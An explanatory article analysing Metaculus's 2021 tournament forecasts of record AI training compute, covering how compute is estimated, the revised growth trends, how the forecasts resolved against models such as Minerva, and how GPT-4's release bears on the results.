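# Forecasts of record AI training compute in Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament

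## How training compute was measured and forecast before 2021

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train one AI system. In early 2021 Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, ran a tournament called Forecasting AI Progress. In some of its questions, forecasters predicted the largest training compute that any AI system would have used by a set date. Metaculus' question group *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* settled at about 13,500 for January 2022, and Metaculus later entered about 31,700 for February 2023. Both values were below the median forecast. A month after the second deadline, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used several times more compute.

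Work that began in 2018 gave the forecasters of 2021 a unit for measuring training compute, a way of estimating it and a widely quoted growth rate, but some of its numbers were doubtful.

### The unit

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The word here means a count of operations, whereas the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s performs 10^15 operations every second, and a petaFLOP/s-day is the work it does at that speed in a day of 86,400 seconds:

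10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

Metaculus writes "petaFLOPS-days" for the same unit. The best-known early use of the unit is in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which compares it to the kilowatt-hour and rounds it to about 10^20 operations. The rounded value is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, but using it to convert operations to petaFLOPS-days gives a figure about 14% too low.

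### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers often leave the total out of their papers, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. One way is to count the operations. In a neural network each connection between units carries a parameter, a number that training adjusts. Running one example through the network (the forward pass) costs about two FLOP per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, so the whole step comes to six. For a language model, which learns from tokens (words or pieces of words), this gives

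training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token counts again each time the model goes through it. In networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days. The figure in the GPT-3 paper is 3,640. GPT-3's training compute was the record when the tournament questions opened.

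The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, the graphics chips on which most training ran. *Estimation*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI to the methods behind its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model whose training took as much work as one V100 chip does in 2,500 days. With a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.3, that makes 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 94 petaFLOP/s-days. The peak speed is partly a guess, because it depends on the number format, which Epoch AI had to infer from the developer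 and the year.

Where both methods are possible, each can be used to check the other. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew wide attention to deep learning, took 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days by OpenAI's count of operations and 0.0058 when estimated from two GPUs running for five and a half days. For a 2016 Google system that searched for good network designs, the two estimates are 22 and 31 petaFLOP/s-days. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's highest confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, its middle grade a factor of ten, and its lowest a factor of about 31. A forecast that differs from the resolved value by a quarter may therefore be within that value's margin of error.

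### The 2018 trend and its revision

*AI and compute* plotted well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaGo Zero was a program from the company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, training compute rose by a factor of more than 300,000, and the fitted line doubled every 3.4 months. At the two-year doubling of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, the same period would have brought a sevenfold rise. (Early accounts of the post say 3.5 months; the original caption, which AI Impacts reproduces, has 3.43.)

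The counting rules behind that line carried over into the forecasting questions. OpenAI estimated the operations a run actually performed rather than the hardware's peak capacity. It counted additions and multiplications as separate operations, ignored differences in numerical precision, and left out ensembles, which combine the answers of several trained models. Forecasters noticed that because precision is ignored, the measured total can rise with no extra spending if developers switch to shorter, less exact numbers, which let the same chips do more operations per second.

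OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, partly because the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could last, since at that pace single experiments would cost billions of dollars within a few years.

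The 2018 growth rate did not last. On OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1,800 petaFLOP/s-days in October 2017. At the 2018 rate, the record would have doubled about nine times in the 31 months before GPT-3 appeared, reaching nearly a million petaFLOP/s-days, but GPT-3 used 3,640.

The fullest revision came a year after the tournament's forecasts, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues assembled data on 123 systems and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. For a separate group of very large models, beginning with an earlier version of AlphaGo in late 2015, they found a doubling time of about ten months. When they used only their data up to the end of 2017, the doubling time was 3.7 months, which roughly reproduced OpenAI's 2018 result and suggests that it was a fair description of its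 period. They think OpenAI's fit combined two groups of models, because a few companies had suddenly begun to spend far more than everyone else, and a single line through both groups is steeper than either group's longer-run trend. They are not confident in this division, and they selected the large models by eye before finding a statistical threshold to match.

Sevilla and colleagues' appendix on record-setting models is closer to what Metaculus asked. They warn against fitting trends to records, because a handful of unusually expensive projects dominate them. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the record doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022. Including those two systems makes the growth rate very uncertain. The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year, while its table gives 8.5 months, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

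### The first forecasts, in 2019

Before the tournament, on a separate site for AI questions, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the most compute, in petaFLOP/s-days, that any published AI system would have used in training by mid-2019 and by mid-2020. In another set of questions, it asked whether, by 2024, there would have been a two-year interval in which the trend failed to double, failed to grow eightfold, or failed to grow 32-fold.

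A group of forecasters held an online workshop on that last set in 2019 and spent much of it defining terms. They defined an experiment as the training of one particular system, excluding the project's other runs and any search for good settings. They dated an experiment by its first public announcement, not by when training finished or a journal accepted the paper. If a developer withheld the details, an order-of-magnitude estimate might be enough, or the question might have to wait.

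The participants were fairly sceptical of the OpenAI trend. Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by more than 130 in two years, but most participants thought an interval with less than 32-fold growth was likely. Their initial point estimates ranged from 60% to 90% for such an interval, from 40% to 60% for one with less than eightfold growth, and from 10% to 30% for one without a doubling. One participant, who expected the trend to slow, gave ranges instead of point estimates and put the chance of an interval without a doubling between 30% and 65%.

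One forecaster in the workshop assumed that the computation chips provide per dollar would double each year, and that spending on the largest projects would too. Training compute would then grow fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years, so eightfold growth over two years should be more likely than not and 32-fold growth less likely than not. Fourfold growth a year is a doubling every six months, the rate that Sevilla and colleagues later found for machine learning as a whole.

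A comment on the mid-2020 question was badly wrong for a different reason. The commenter counted about 15 noteworthy projects in seven years, calculated that the last one before the deadline should arrive in around 11 months, and allowed for just over three doublings of training compute by then. They started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which they put at 28,000 petaFLOP/s-days, and forecast more than 200,000. GPT-3, which appeared a month before the deadline, used less than a fiftieth of that.

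Most of the error was in the starting point. DeepMind later reported that it had trained 12 AlphaStar agents, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. One calculation by the hardware method, at 33% utilisation, gives about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2,300 petaFLOP/s-days. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1,270 petaFLOP/s-days. Based on the lower figure, the commenter's starting estimate was about 22 times too high, and the commenter then overstated the growth to GPT-3 by a factor of about three. DeepMind showed an earlier version of AlphaStar in January 2019, so the comparison is rough, but a different growth rate would not have made the forecast accurate.

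Metaculus also posed an early yes-or-no question, *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations before* (2019), with a deadline at the end of 2019. The threshold was 6.02 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6,970 petaFLOP/s-days. The question was open from January to March 2019, drew 68 forecasters and ended with a community forecast of 70%. It resolved No in February 2020.

OpenAI's trend and the high estimates for AlphaStar make the 70% forecast easy to understand. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1,800, the threshold was less than two doublings away, or about seven months at OpenAI's rate, and the deadline was more than two years after AlphaGo Zero. Anyone who believed the high estimates for AlphaStar, which began at 10,000 in the workshop, would have thought the threshold had already been crossed. By giving only 70%, the forecasters discounted the trend considerably, but still too little.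 AlphaStar reached less than a fifth of the threshold on Epoch AI's figure, and GPT-3 reached about half of it five months after the deadline. A single miss at 70% is weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement, since events at that probability should fail to happen three times in ten.

### Which system held the record

All of this depends on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which has since fallen sharply. Epoch AI formerly described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. As of August 2026, its table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/240 of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's other estimates have held up well.

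| System | Date in Epoch AI's table | Earlier estimate (petaFLOP/s-days) | Epoch AI, 2026 (FLOP) | Epoch AI, 2026 (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's neural translation system | September 2016 | 79 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^21 | 76 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | about 1,800 (OpenAI) | 6.5 × 10^20 | 7.5 |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | 10,000 to 28,000 (forecasters in 2019) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1,270 |
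| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | 800 (OpenAI) | 6.7 × 10^22 | 775 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,590 |

The table in Epoch AI's database includes no reason for the cut. Epoch AI may have changed which computation it counts, since a program that learns from self-play uses a great deal of computation to generate its own games as well as to adjust its parameters. The new figure and older cost estimates for AlphaGo Zero are unlikely to cover the same work. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough figures of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. At GPT-3's price per operation, the new figure of 7.5 petaFLOP/s-days would cost less than $10,000.

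The choice between them changes the history that a forecaster would extrapolate. In the 2022 dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero used more compute than GPT-3, so GPT-3 never held the record. On OpenAI's figure, the record only doubled between October 2017 and May 2020, and the slow interval that the workshop had thought fairly unlikely was well under way when it met. On Epoch AI's current figures, Google's translation system held the record, at 76 petaFLOP/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero never did. By the dates in the table, the record then rose by only about a third in three years, before growing about 35-fold between September 2019 and the release of GPT-3 in May 2020.

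Even the mid-2019 question has no single answer. With the old estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the answer is about 1,800. With the new estimate, and excluding the early AlphaStar, it is about 800 if systems are dated by their announcement, because OpenAI had already announced OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program. If they are dated as in Epoch AI's table, it is about 100, the figure for an image classifier from 2018.

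## What forecasters predicted in early 2021

Metaculus next asked about the compute record as one of many questions in a much larger project. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. This led to a public tournament with $50,000 in prizes, which opened in December 2020. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) counts 111 questions, which looked from six months to more than six years ahead. They covered benchmark scores, numbers of research papers, economic indicators and computing power.

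### Rounds, prizes and scoring

According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the tournament aimed to collect a massive dataset of forecasts over many time-frames, which Metaculus would use to train models that combine individual forecasts. Three of the six advisory board members worked at OpenAI, whose GPT-3 held the record for training compute.

Metaculus divided the main questions into three rounds of about 30 each. The top five forecasters in each round shared a prize, and so did the top five overall.

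| Round | How far ahead | Closed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 6 months | mid-February 2021 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | 12 months | mid-March 2021 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | 24 months | mid-April 2021 | $7,500 |
| All three together | – | – | $20,000 |

The remaining $6,500 went to essays on the long-term future of AI.

The scoring rule gave forecasters their best expected score if they reported what they believed. They earned points for accuracy and further points for being more accurate than the crowd. Metaculus averaged each score over the time a question was open, which rewarded forecasting early and updating on news. To win money in a round, a participant had to answer every question in it. This gave Metaculus a fuller dataset, but some of the compute forecasts probably came from people who had no special interest in compute and answered those questions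 to qualify for prize money.

The January 2022 compute question fell within the period that counted for prizes. Metaculus' documents are inconsistent about whether the February 2023 question did. In its FAQ, Metaculus told participants that anything beyond about mid-February 2022 would not count towards their performance. But the tournament rules offered $7,500 for questions 24 months ahead, and the launch announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, promised prizes for two-year forecasts. In a December 2020 note, Metaculus described the unscored questions as usually running for more than two years, which makes a two-year question a borderline case.

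If Metaculus had applied the February 2022 cut-off strictly, the Deep Learning Prize would have had little or nothing to score. The tournament page also gives an end date of 1 May 2023, which would have allowed Metaculus to wait for the February 2023 results. The second compute question may therefore well have counted towards the prize money. A forecaster who had read only the FAQ would have thought it didn't count, and would have had less reason to work hard on it.

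Hypermind, a French and American prediction market company, held a parallel contest. ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* describes 26 questions, open from 16 February to 9 April 2021, with about $7,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy also paid for this contest, through a contract that Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021) lists at $121,124. Metaculus barred its participants from answering the same questions on Hypermind, which should have kept the two groups of forecasters mostly separate. All the forecasts discussed below come from Metaculus.

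### The compute questions

Metaculus opened the compute question on 14 January 2021 as a group, with a separate forecast for each date under one heading. Forecasters predicted the largest amount of compute, in petaFLOP/s-days, "ever used in training an AI experiment" as of each date. The first date was 14 January 2022 and the second was in mid-February 2023. The group also had later dates, one of which Metaculus has yet to resolve. For January 2022, forecasters could spread their probability over values up to one million petaFLOP/s-days and assign the rest to "above one million".

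Because the question included the word "ever", the answer could fall only if somebody revised the estimate for an old system. In practice, GPT-3's 3,640 was the minimum.

The saved copies of the question page lack its resolution criteria and fine print, so it is unclear whether a system was dated by the end of its training or by its publication, and whose estimate of training compute was used when a developer gave no figure. The definitions from the 2019 workshop applied to other questions, and Metaculus may have changed them. The tournament rules add only that Metaculus would decide all resolutions at its discretion.

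The rule for dating models could have changed the result at the second deadline, because GPT-4 came out a month later. The choice of compute estimate could also have changed a result, because an error of a factor of two or three would move the answer across much of the range that forecasters thought likely.

### The forecasts

Metaculus combines individual forecasts in two ways. The community prediction is the plain aggregate on the question page, and the Metaculus prediction gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Prieto uses the Metaculus prediction as it stood when each question closed. It combined 129 predictions from 42 forecasters for January 2022, and 114 from 31 for February 2023. The tournament questions in Prieto's analysis had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, so both compute questions were towards the low end, especially the one for February 2023.

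The questions almost certainly closed in mid-March and mid-April 2021. Another question about January 2022 closed on 14 March (Metaculus, 2021), and *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (Metaculus, 2021), which asked about February 2023, closed on 14 April. The recorded gaps between closing and resolution, 372 and 670 days, are consistent with these dates.

The table below gives the quartiles of the Metaculus prediction, with 25% of the probability below the lower quartile and 75% below the upper quartile. The last two rows extend OpenAI's 2018 trend, starting from GPT-3.

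| Forecast | petaFLOP/s-days | Multiple of GPT-3 | Implied doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022, lower quartile | 8,407 | 2.3 | 16 |
| January 2022, median | 16,229 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| January 2022, upper quartile | 31,621 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| February 2023, lower quartile | 26,933 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| February 2023, median | 57,278 | 15.7 | 8.2 |
| February 2023, upper quartile | 116,672 | 32 | 6.5 |
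| 2018 trend to January 2022 | about 190,000 | 51 | 3.43 |
| 2018 trend to February 2023 | about 2.6 million | 710 | 3.43 |

The weighting made a modest difference. On the January 2022 question page, Metaculus shows community quartiles of 7,718, 16,980 and 37,330. The median is about 5% higher than in the weighted version, and the upper quartile is 4.8 times the lower one, compared with 3.8 times in the weighted version.

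### What the medians implied about growth

The doubling times in the table come from a short calculation. GPT-3 appeared at the end of May 2020, about 19.5 months before the first deadline and 32.5 months before the second. Then

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(forecast ÷ 3,640)

The median forecast for January 2022 was 16,229, about 4.46 times the earlier record of 3,640. That is 2.16 doublings in 19.5 months, or about one every nine months. The record would therefore grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year up to January 2022, and about 2.8 a year over the whole period to February 2023. OpenAI's 2018 rate is equivalent to a factor of about 11 a year.

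The forecasters largely no longer expected the 2018 trend to continue. Their median was about a twelfth of the extrapolated value for January 2022 and about one forty-fifth for February 2023. Even the upper quartiles correspond to a doubling about every six months. The community prediction for January 2022 put the chance of a record above one million at only 0.8%.

These numbers depend a good deal on the starting point. GPT-3 had already held the record for more than seven months when the questions opened, and an extrapolation from May 2020 assumes that the record should have kept rising during that time. From 14 January 2021, the first median implies growth by a factor of 4.5 in exactly one year. Extrapolating the 2018 rate from the same date gives about 41,000 for January 2022, which is about 2.5 times the median, compared with 12 times when starting from May 2020. That figure is still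 above the upper quartile, so the forecasters expected a slowdown from either starting point.

The two medians differ by a factor of 3.5 over 13 months, or about 3.2 per year. This is weak evidence that forecasters expected growth to speed up a little after January 2022, because the second question closed a month later than the first and had fewer forecasters.

### The case for a slowdown

Cost was the obvious reason to doubt that the 2018 trend would resume. The 2021 blog post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. It estimates that returning to the trend would have taken around 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $200 million to $1.5 billion. GPT-3 itself may have cost $5 million to $12 million.

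Lohn and Musser (2022) published a much fuller version of the argument in January 2022, too late for the forecasters to use. Their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has the same main title as OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute*. They thought the trend had a few years left at most and that the slowdown might already have begun.

Lohn and Musser's cost estimate starts from the rental price of Google's TPU v3 chips. If the chips ran at their full advertised speed, one petaFLOP/s-day would cost about $450, and training GPT-3 would cost about $1.65 million. They chose low prices to avoid overstating the problem, and they consider $4.6 million a more accurate figure for GPT-3. Their trendline reaches just over one million petaFLOP/s-days at the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million. By May 2023, a single training run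 would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, which they put at $13.25 billion, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

Cheaper chips would only slightly delay the date when the projected cost of training exceeds US GDP. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that the computation available per dollar had been doubling only every three to five years over the previous decade. If it doubled every four years, that date would be five months later, in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027.

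The part of this argument about chip prices is weaker than it looks. Lohn and Musser point out that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017, but they compare the chips at a fixed precision of 32 bits per number. Developers were moving to shorter numbers, which by Lohn and Musser's own account let the newest chips train models two to three times faster than in 2017. If a count of operations ignores precision, as OpenAI's did, those gains raise the record for training compute.

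The number of chips was the other main constraint. Lohn and Musser estimate that about 35 million AI chips a year were reaching data centres, and they assume that each lasts three years. They find that, on their trendline, training a single model at the end of 2025 would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. The supply figure is very rough, partly because it treats the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue as the share of chips sold. But at the 2018 rate, demand grows tenfold in about 11 months, so even a tenfold error in supply would shift the date by less than a year. Lohn and Musser also expected trouble coordinating very large runs, because passing data between many processors causes congestion.

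Lohn and Musser's claim that the 3.4-month doubling continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3 is harder to accept. If OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero was right, the slowdown had begun well before they wrote. OpenAI measured a rise of more than 300,000 times from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Lohn and Musser put GPT-3 at 600,000 times the compute of AlexNet, which leaves at most one further doubling in the next 31 months. GPT-3 also fell well below their own trendline, which stands at 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days on its release date.

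The limits on money and chips were good reasons to reject an extrapolation to 2.6 million petaFLOP/s-days, but they do much less to explain the median forecast of 57,278. If GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train, a run of the median size would have cost about $72 million at the same price per operation, or about $45 million if computation per dollar doubled every four years. A run at the upper quartile would have cost under $150 million. Large technology companies could afford several times that, and none of Lohn and Musser's limits applied at that scale. Forecasters who went as low as the median must have been relying on something else, perhaps the record's recent history. On the figures then in use, the record had only doubled between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

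## The 2022 and 2023 results, and GPT-4

The table compares the medians of the Metaculus prediction with the values that Metaculus accepted as the answers.

| Date | Median forecast (petaFLOP/s-days) | Resolution (petaFLOP/s-days) | Forecast ÷ resolution | Likely system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2022 | 16,229 | 13,542 | 1.20 | Megatron-Turing NLG 530B |
| Mid-February 2023 | 57,278 | 31,713 | 1.81 | Minerva 540B |

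The medians were 20% and 81% too high, but both outcomes fell between the lower quartile and the median. Two simple forecasts would have done much worse. A forecast that GPT-3 would keep the record would have been too low by factors of 3.7 and 8.7, and one that extended OpenAI's 2018 trend from GPT-3 would have been too high by factors of about 14 and 82.

Measured from GPT-3 to either outcome, the record doubled about every ten months, while the median forecasts implied doubling times of 9.0 and 8.2 months. The 81% overestimate therefore comes from a fairly small error in the growth rate, compounded over almost three years. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of roughly ten months for very large models. Extending GPT-3 at that rate gives about 14,000 for January 2022 and 35,000 for February 2023, both closer to the outcomes than the median forecasts were. But the forecasters did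 not have that paper, and its data already covered most of the period from GPT-3 to January 2022.

### The systems behind the answers

Metaculus' question page gives the results without naming a system. Converting them back to FLOP helps to identify the likely ones:

13,542 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP

31,713 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 2.74 × 10^24 FLOP

The unrounded February 2023 result is 31,712.96, which is almost exactly 2.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Metaculus probably took a published estimate in FLOP and converted it. The table below gives Epoch AI's later estimates for the main candidates.

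| System | Developer | Published | FLOP | petaFLOP/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4,280 |
| FLAN 137B | Google | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 23,100 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 9,950 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 7,290 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 11,600 |
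| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 28,900 |
| Minerva | Google | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 31,300 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30,100 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 243,000 |

Minerva fits the February 2023 result well. Google made this language model for mathematical and scientific problems by training PaLM further on technical text, and its total includes the compute used to train PaLM. If Metaculus had not counted the extra training, the answer would have been PaLM's 28,900, still between the lower quartile and the median. GPT-3.5 is so close to both models that the estimates can't reliably rank the three.

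Megatron-Turing NLG is probably the source of the January 2022 result, but the match is less certain. TechSpot's *Microsoft and Nvidia created the world's largest, most powerful language model* reports that it has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and that the companies trained it on a supercomputer with 560 servers of eight A100 chips each. Epoch AI currently estimates its training compute at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter below the 1.17 × 10^24 that Metaculus used. The counting formula gives Epoch AI's figure if the model was trained on about 270 billion tokens.

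An estimate based on the hardware could easily have been higher. If the run lasted a month, which is a guess, all 4,480 chips at 30% utilisation would have performed about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two, and their series of record-setting models ends at around 10^24 FLOP in early 2022. Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, came out two months after Megatron-Turing NLG and used less compute, so it never held the record.

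Epoch AI's current figures put ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a Chinese language model from December 2021, slightly ahead of Megatron-Turing NLG, which therefore did not hold the record in January 2022 either. The median forecast would be 40% too high instead of 20% if measured against ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and 30% too low if measured against FLAN, at 23,100.

But the FLAN figure is doubtful. Google made FLAN by fine-tuning the language model behind its LaMDA chatbot, and Epoch AI lists LaMDA at 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the FLAN figure. Fine-tuning normally adds little compute, so the two entries are hard to reconcile. With records this uncertain, a 20% miss doesn't show that the January 2022 forecast was biased.

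Another version of Metaculus' group page shows 321,000 for the January 2022 date instead of 13,500. This is probably a display error, because 321,000 exceeds even the estimate for GPT-4 and the forecast has the same score on both versions.

### How the forecasts scored

Metaculus scores a forecast by the probability density it assigns to the true value. The log score is the logarithm of that density, on a scale where a uniform forecast over the question's range scores zero. Higher scores are better, and a score is negative if the forecast assigns less density to the true value than the uniform forecast does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site mixes a small uniform distribution into every forecast to prevent extreme scores.

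Both compute forecasts scored 0.87 when their questions closed. Prieto explains the score using base-2 logarithms, so 0.87 would mean about 1.8 times the density of the uniform guess. The tournament's median score was 0.868 and its average was 0.701, so the compute forecasts' scores were typical of the tournament. The average for all resolved Metaculus questions with a numerical or date answer was 2.17.

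The score depends on the width of the forecast and the range of the question, as well as on the distance between the median and the outcome, so equal scores don't mean that the two forecasts were equally close. A uniform guess is also a weak baseline here, because cost alone made the upper end of the January 2022 range implausible.

Prieto's results spreadsheet also gives the percentile of each outcome, the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the true value. It has the 29th percentile for February 2023 and the 12th for January 2022. The January figure contradicts the quartiles in the same row. A quarter of the probability lay below 8,407, so an outcome of 13,542 can't be below the 25th percentile. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the lower quartile and the median gives

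25 + 25 × ln(13,542 ÷ 8,407) ÷ ln(16,229 ÷ 8,407) ≈ 43

The community prediction's quartiles also put the January 2022 outcome at about the 43rd percentile, near the middle of the forecast. Anyone who uses the 12% figure will wrongly conclude that the forecasters were much too optimistic about growth. For February 2023, the same method gives about the 30th percentile, close to the spreadsheet's 29th.

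### Did forecasters overestimate compute?

Prieto analysed the 69 tournament questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 and concluded that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute. The test uses the outcomes' percentiles, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if forecasts are unbiased. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

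Overall, the 69 outcomes were consistent with an even spread across the forecast ranges, but the categories differed. Progress landed in the top quarter of the forecast on 15 of the 32 benchmark questions, where one would expect eight. The outcomes for compute and for numbers of research papers were mostly low. Those for economic indicators were slightly low, but not by enough to rule out chance.

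The compute category has only ten questions, two of which are about training runs. Six concern the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers: three on its combined speed, two on the American share and one on the top machine. Prieto doubts that the list is very informative about AI, because most of its machines run numerical simulations and some of the fastest have no GPUs.

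The other two questions, on how much graphics performance a dollar would buy, had by far the worst scores in the tournament. The median forecast was 54% too high for June 2021 and almost three times too high for January 2022, with log scores of −8.07 and −5.67. Prieto blames a temporary jump in GPU prices, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Without these two questions, the tournament's average log score would have been about 0.93 instead of 0.70.

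They also account for much of the apparent bias. The ten compute questions have an average percentile of 24. For ten independent, unbiased forecasts, the average would have a standard deviation of about 9 points around 50, so 24 is nearly three standard deviations too low. Without the GPU questions, and with the January 2022 percentile corrected to 43, the remaining eight average 34, only about one and a half standard deviations below 50. Even that probably overstates the evidence for bias, since three of the eight measure the same total at different dates. The training compute forecasts do lean in the direction Prieto describes, but outcomes at about the 43rd and 29th percentiles are not unusual for an unbiased forecaster.

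Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, raised two objections to the scoring in a comment on 1 August 2023. One was that Prieto had cited the share of forecasts that beat a uniform guess, about 70%, a measure that can make good forecasting look mediocre. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats a uniform guess only two times in three, because it gives the less common totals a lower probability than the uniform guess does.

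Mühlbacher's other objection matters more for the compute questions. Many tournament questions closed over a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so Mühlbacher called it "a bit unfair" to compare their scores at closing time with the site average. Mühlbacher suggested averaging scores over time instead, but expected broadly similar results.

Prieto replied the next day and accepted that the time gap was an important caveat if other questions on the site usually closed much nearer to resolution, which Prieto had not checked. On the dice, Prieto agreed that a better-informed baseline should replace the uniform one where it exists, but had assumed none existed for these questions. For compute, the costs and the history of the record arguably did provide one. Prieto was still about 80% confident that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress, but thought the evidence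 of bias in the other categories was much weaker.

Prieto found no relation between the log score and the time left until resolution, which is some evidence against the objection. But the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 points per day. At the lower end, an extra year would lower the score by about 0.7 points, half the gap between the tournament average and the site average. The compute questions closed one to two years before they resolved, so the wait could explain a good part of their low scores.

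For January 2022, Metaculus gives the community prediction a baseline score of 26.7, which is a rescaled log score averaged over the time the question was open. The average baseline score on continuous questions was 13 as of November 2023, so the compute forecast scored about twice the average. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the forecast did, because the average seems to include individual forecasters, and the community prediction usually beats most of them. Still, the forecast looks good on this time-averaged score, although it looks poor beside the site average of 2.17.

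### GPT-4 and the choice of date

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a month after the second deadline. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 243,000 petaFLOP/s-days. That is 7.7 times the February 2023 resolution, 4.2 times the median forecast and about twice the upper quartile.

A month's delay explains little of the gap. At the growth rate implied by the median, moving the deadline to mid-March would have raised the forecast by about 9%, to roughly 62,000. The published record had not changed since Minerva in June 2022, and Metaculus measured it just before a very large jump.

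GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about six months before the February 2023 question resolved, according to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanied the release. The question was about the most compute "ever used in training", so on a literal reading GPT-4 qualified.

Metaculus' answer of 31,713 fits a rule that counts a system once it is published, as the 2019 workshop had done. Under that rule, the median was 81% too high, an error of less than one doubling. If a system counts once its training ends, the answer is about 243,000 and the same median was 76% too low, an error of about 2.1 doublings. If the forecast was roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 fell at about its 91st percentile, so the forecasters thought a run of that size was unlikely but had not ruled it out.

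The January 2022 result could change in the same way. Google published PaLM less than three months after that deadline. If PaLM's main training run finished by mid-January, a training-date rule would make the answer about 28,900, and the median of 16,229 would be 44% too low. Under that rule, forecasters may have underestimated the record both times.

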